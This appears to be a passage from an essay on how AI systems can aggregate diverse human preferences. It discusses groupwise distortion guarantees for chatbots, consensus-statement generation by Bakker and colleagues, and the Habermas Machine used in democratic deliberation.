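A chatbot with user accounts can avoid some of these conflicts by giving different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a way to do this when people belong to several overlapping groups. The method measures each group's result against the best single lottery for that group, so it doesn't require comparing one group's utility with another's. Given enough preference comparisons, the loss for every group stays within the limit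 that Gölz and colleagues found for the population as a whole. The loss nearly disappears for a group whose members all have the same favourite answer, if the model is free to give it.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. The worst-treated group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning, meaning that the best single lottery for that group would have been 8% better than what it got, instead of 28% better. The method works for chatbots because they can give different people different answers, but it wouldn't help an AI that had to choose one future for X, Y and Z to share.

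### Statements that a group can accept

When people have to share a result, an AI can try to find one that all of them will endorse. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to read a few people's opinions on a question and write a statement they might agree on. It drafted 16 statements and chose the one with the highest predicted average welfare. People agreed with these statements more than with those from simpler versions of the model, on both more and less divisive questions.

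That is averaging, but the choice of rule seems to have made little difference. According to Moore and colleagues, Bakker and colleagues also tried the Nash product and maximin. All three rules improved on a model that ignored individual preferences and performed about equally well.

A likely reason is that the drafts were already attempts at consensus. Suppose three people rate two drafts from 1 to 7. Averaging ranks a draft rated 7, 7 and 2 above one rated 5, 5 and 5, while the Nash product and maximin rank the second draft higher. If nearly all the drafts are like the second, the rules will rarely choose different ones. A superintelligence that was good at inventing futures nobody hated might likewise make the choice of rule less important, but only where such futures exist.

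Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a similar system, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups in Britain discussed subjects such as Brexit, immigration and universal childcare. Each person wrote an opinion, and the system drafted a group statement, then revised it in response to the group's criticisms. Tessler and colleagues designed the system to write statements that would get the highest approval ratings from the group.

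The study's 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Tessler and colleagues add that the statements gave prominence to dissenting views instead of simply following the majority. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay on the system, notes that there has been "relatively little empirical work" on how well such tools perform.

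People's views often moved closer together during the process, a small, real example of what Yudkowsky hoped for when he asked what people would want if they had grown up farther together. This convergence is encouraging if people changed their minds because they understood one another's reasons, and less so if they were only responding to skilful wording. People can also accept a statement more easily than a decision. Two people might both endorse a statement that the minimum wage should protect workers without ruining small businesses, and then vote for different minimum wages.
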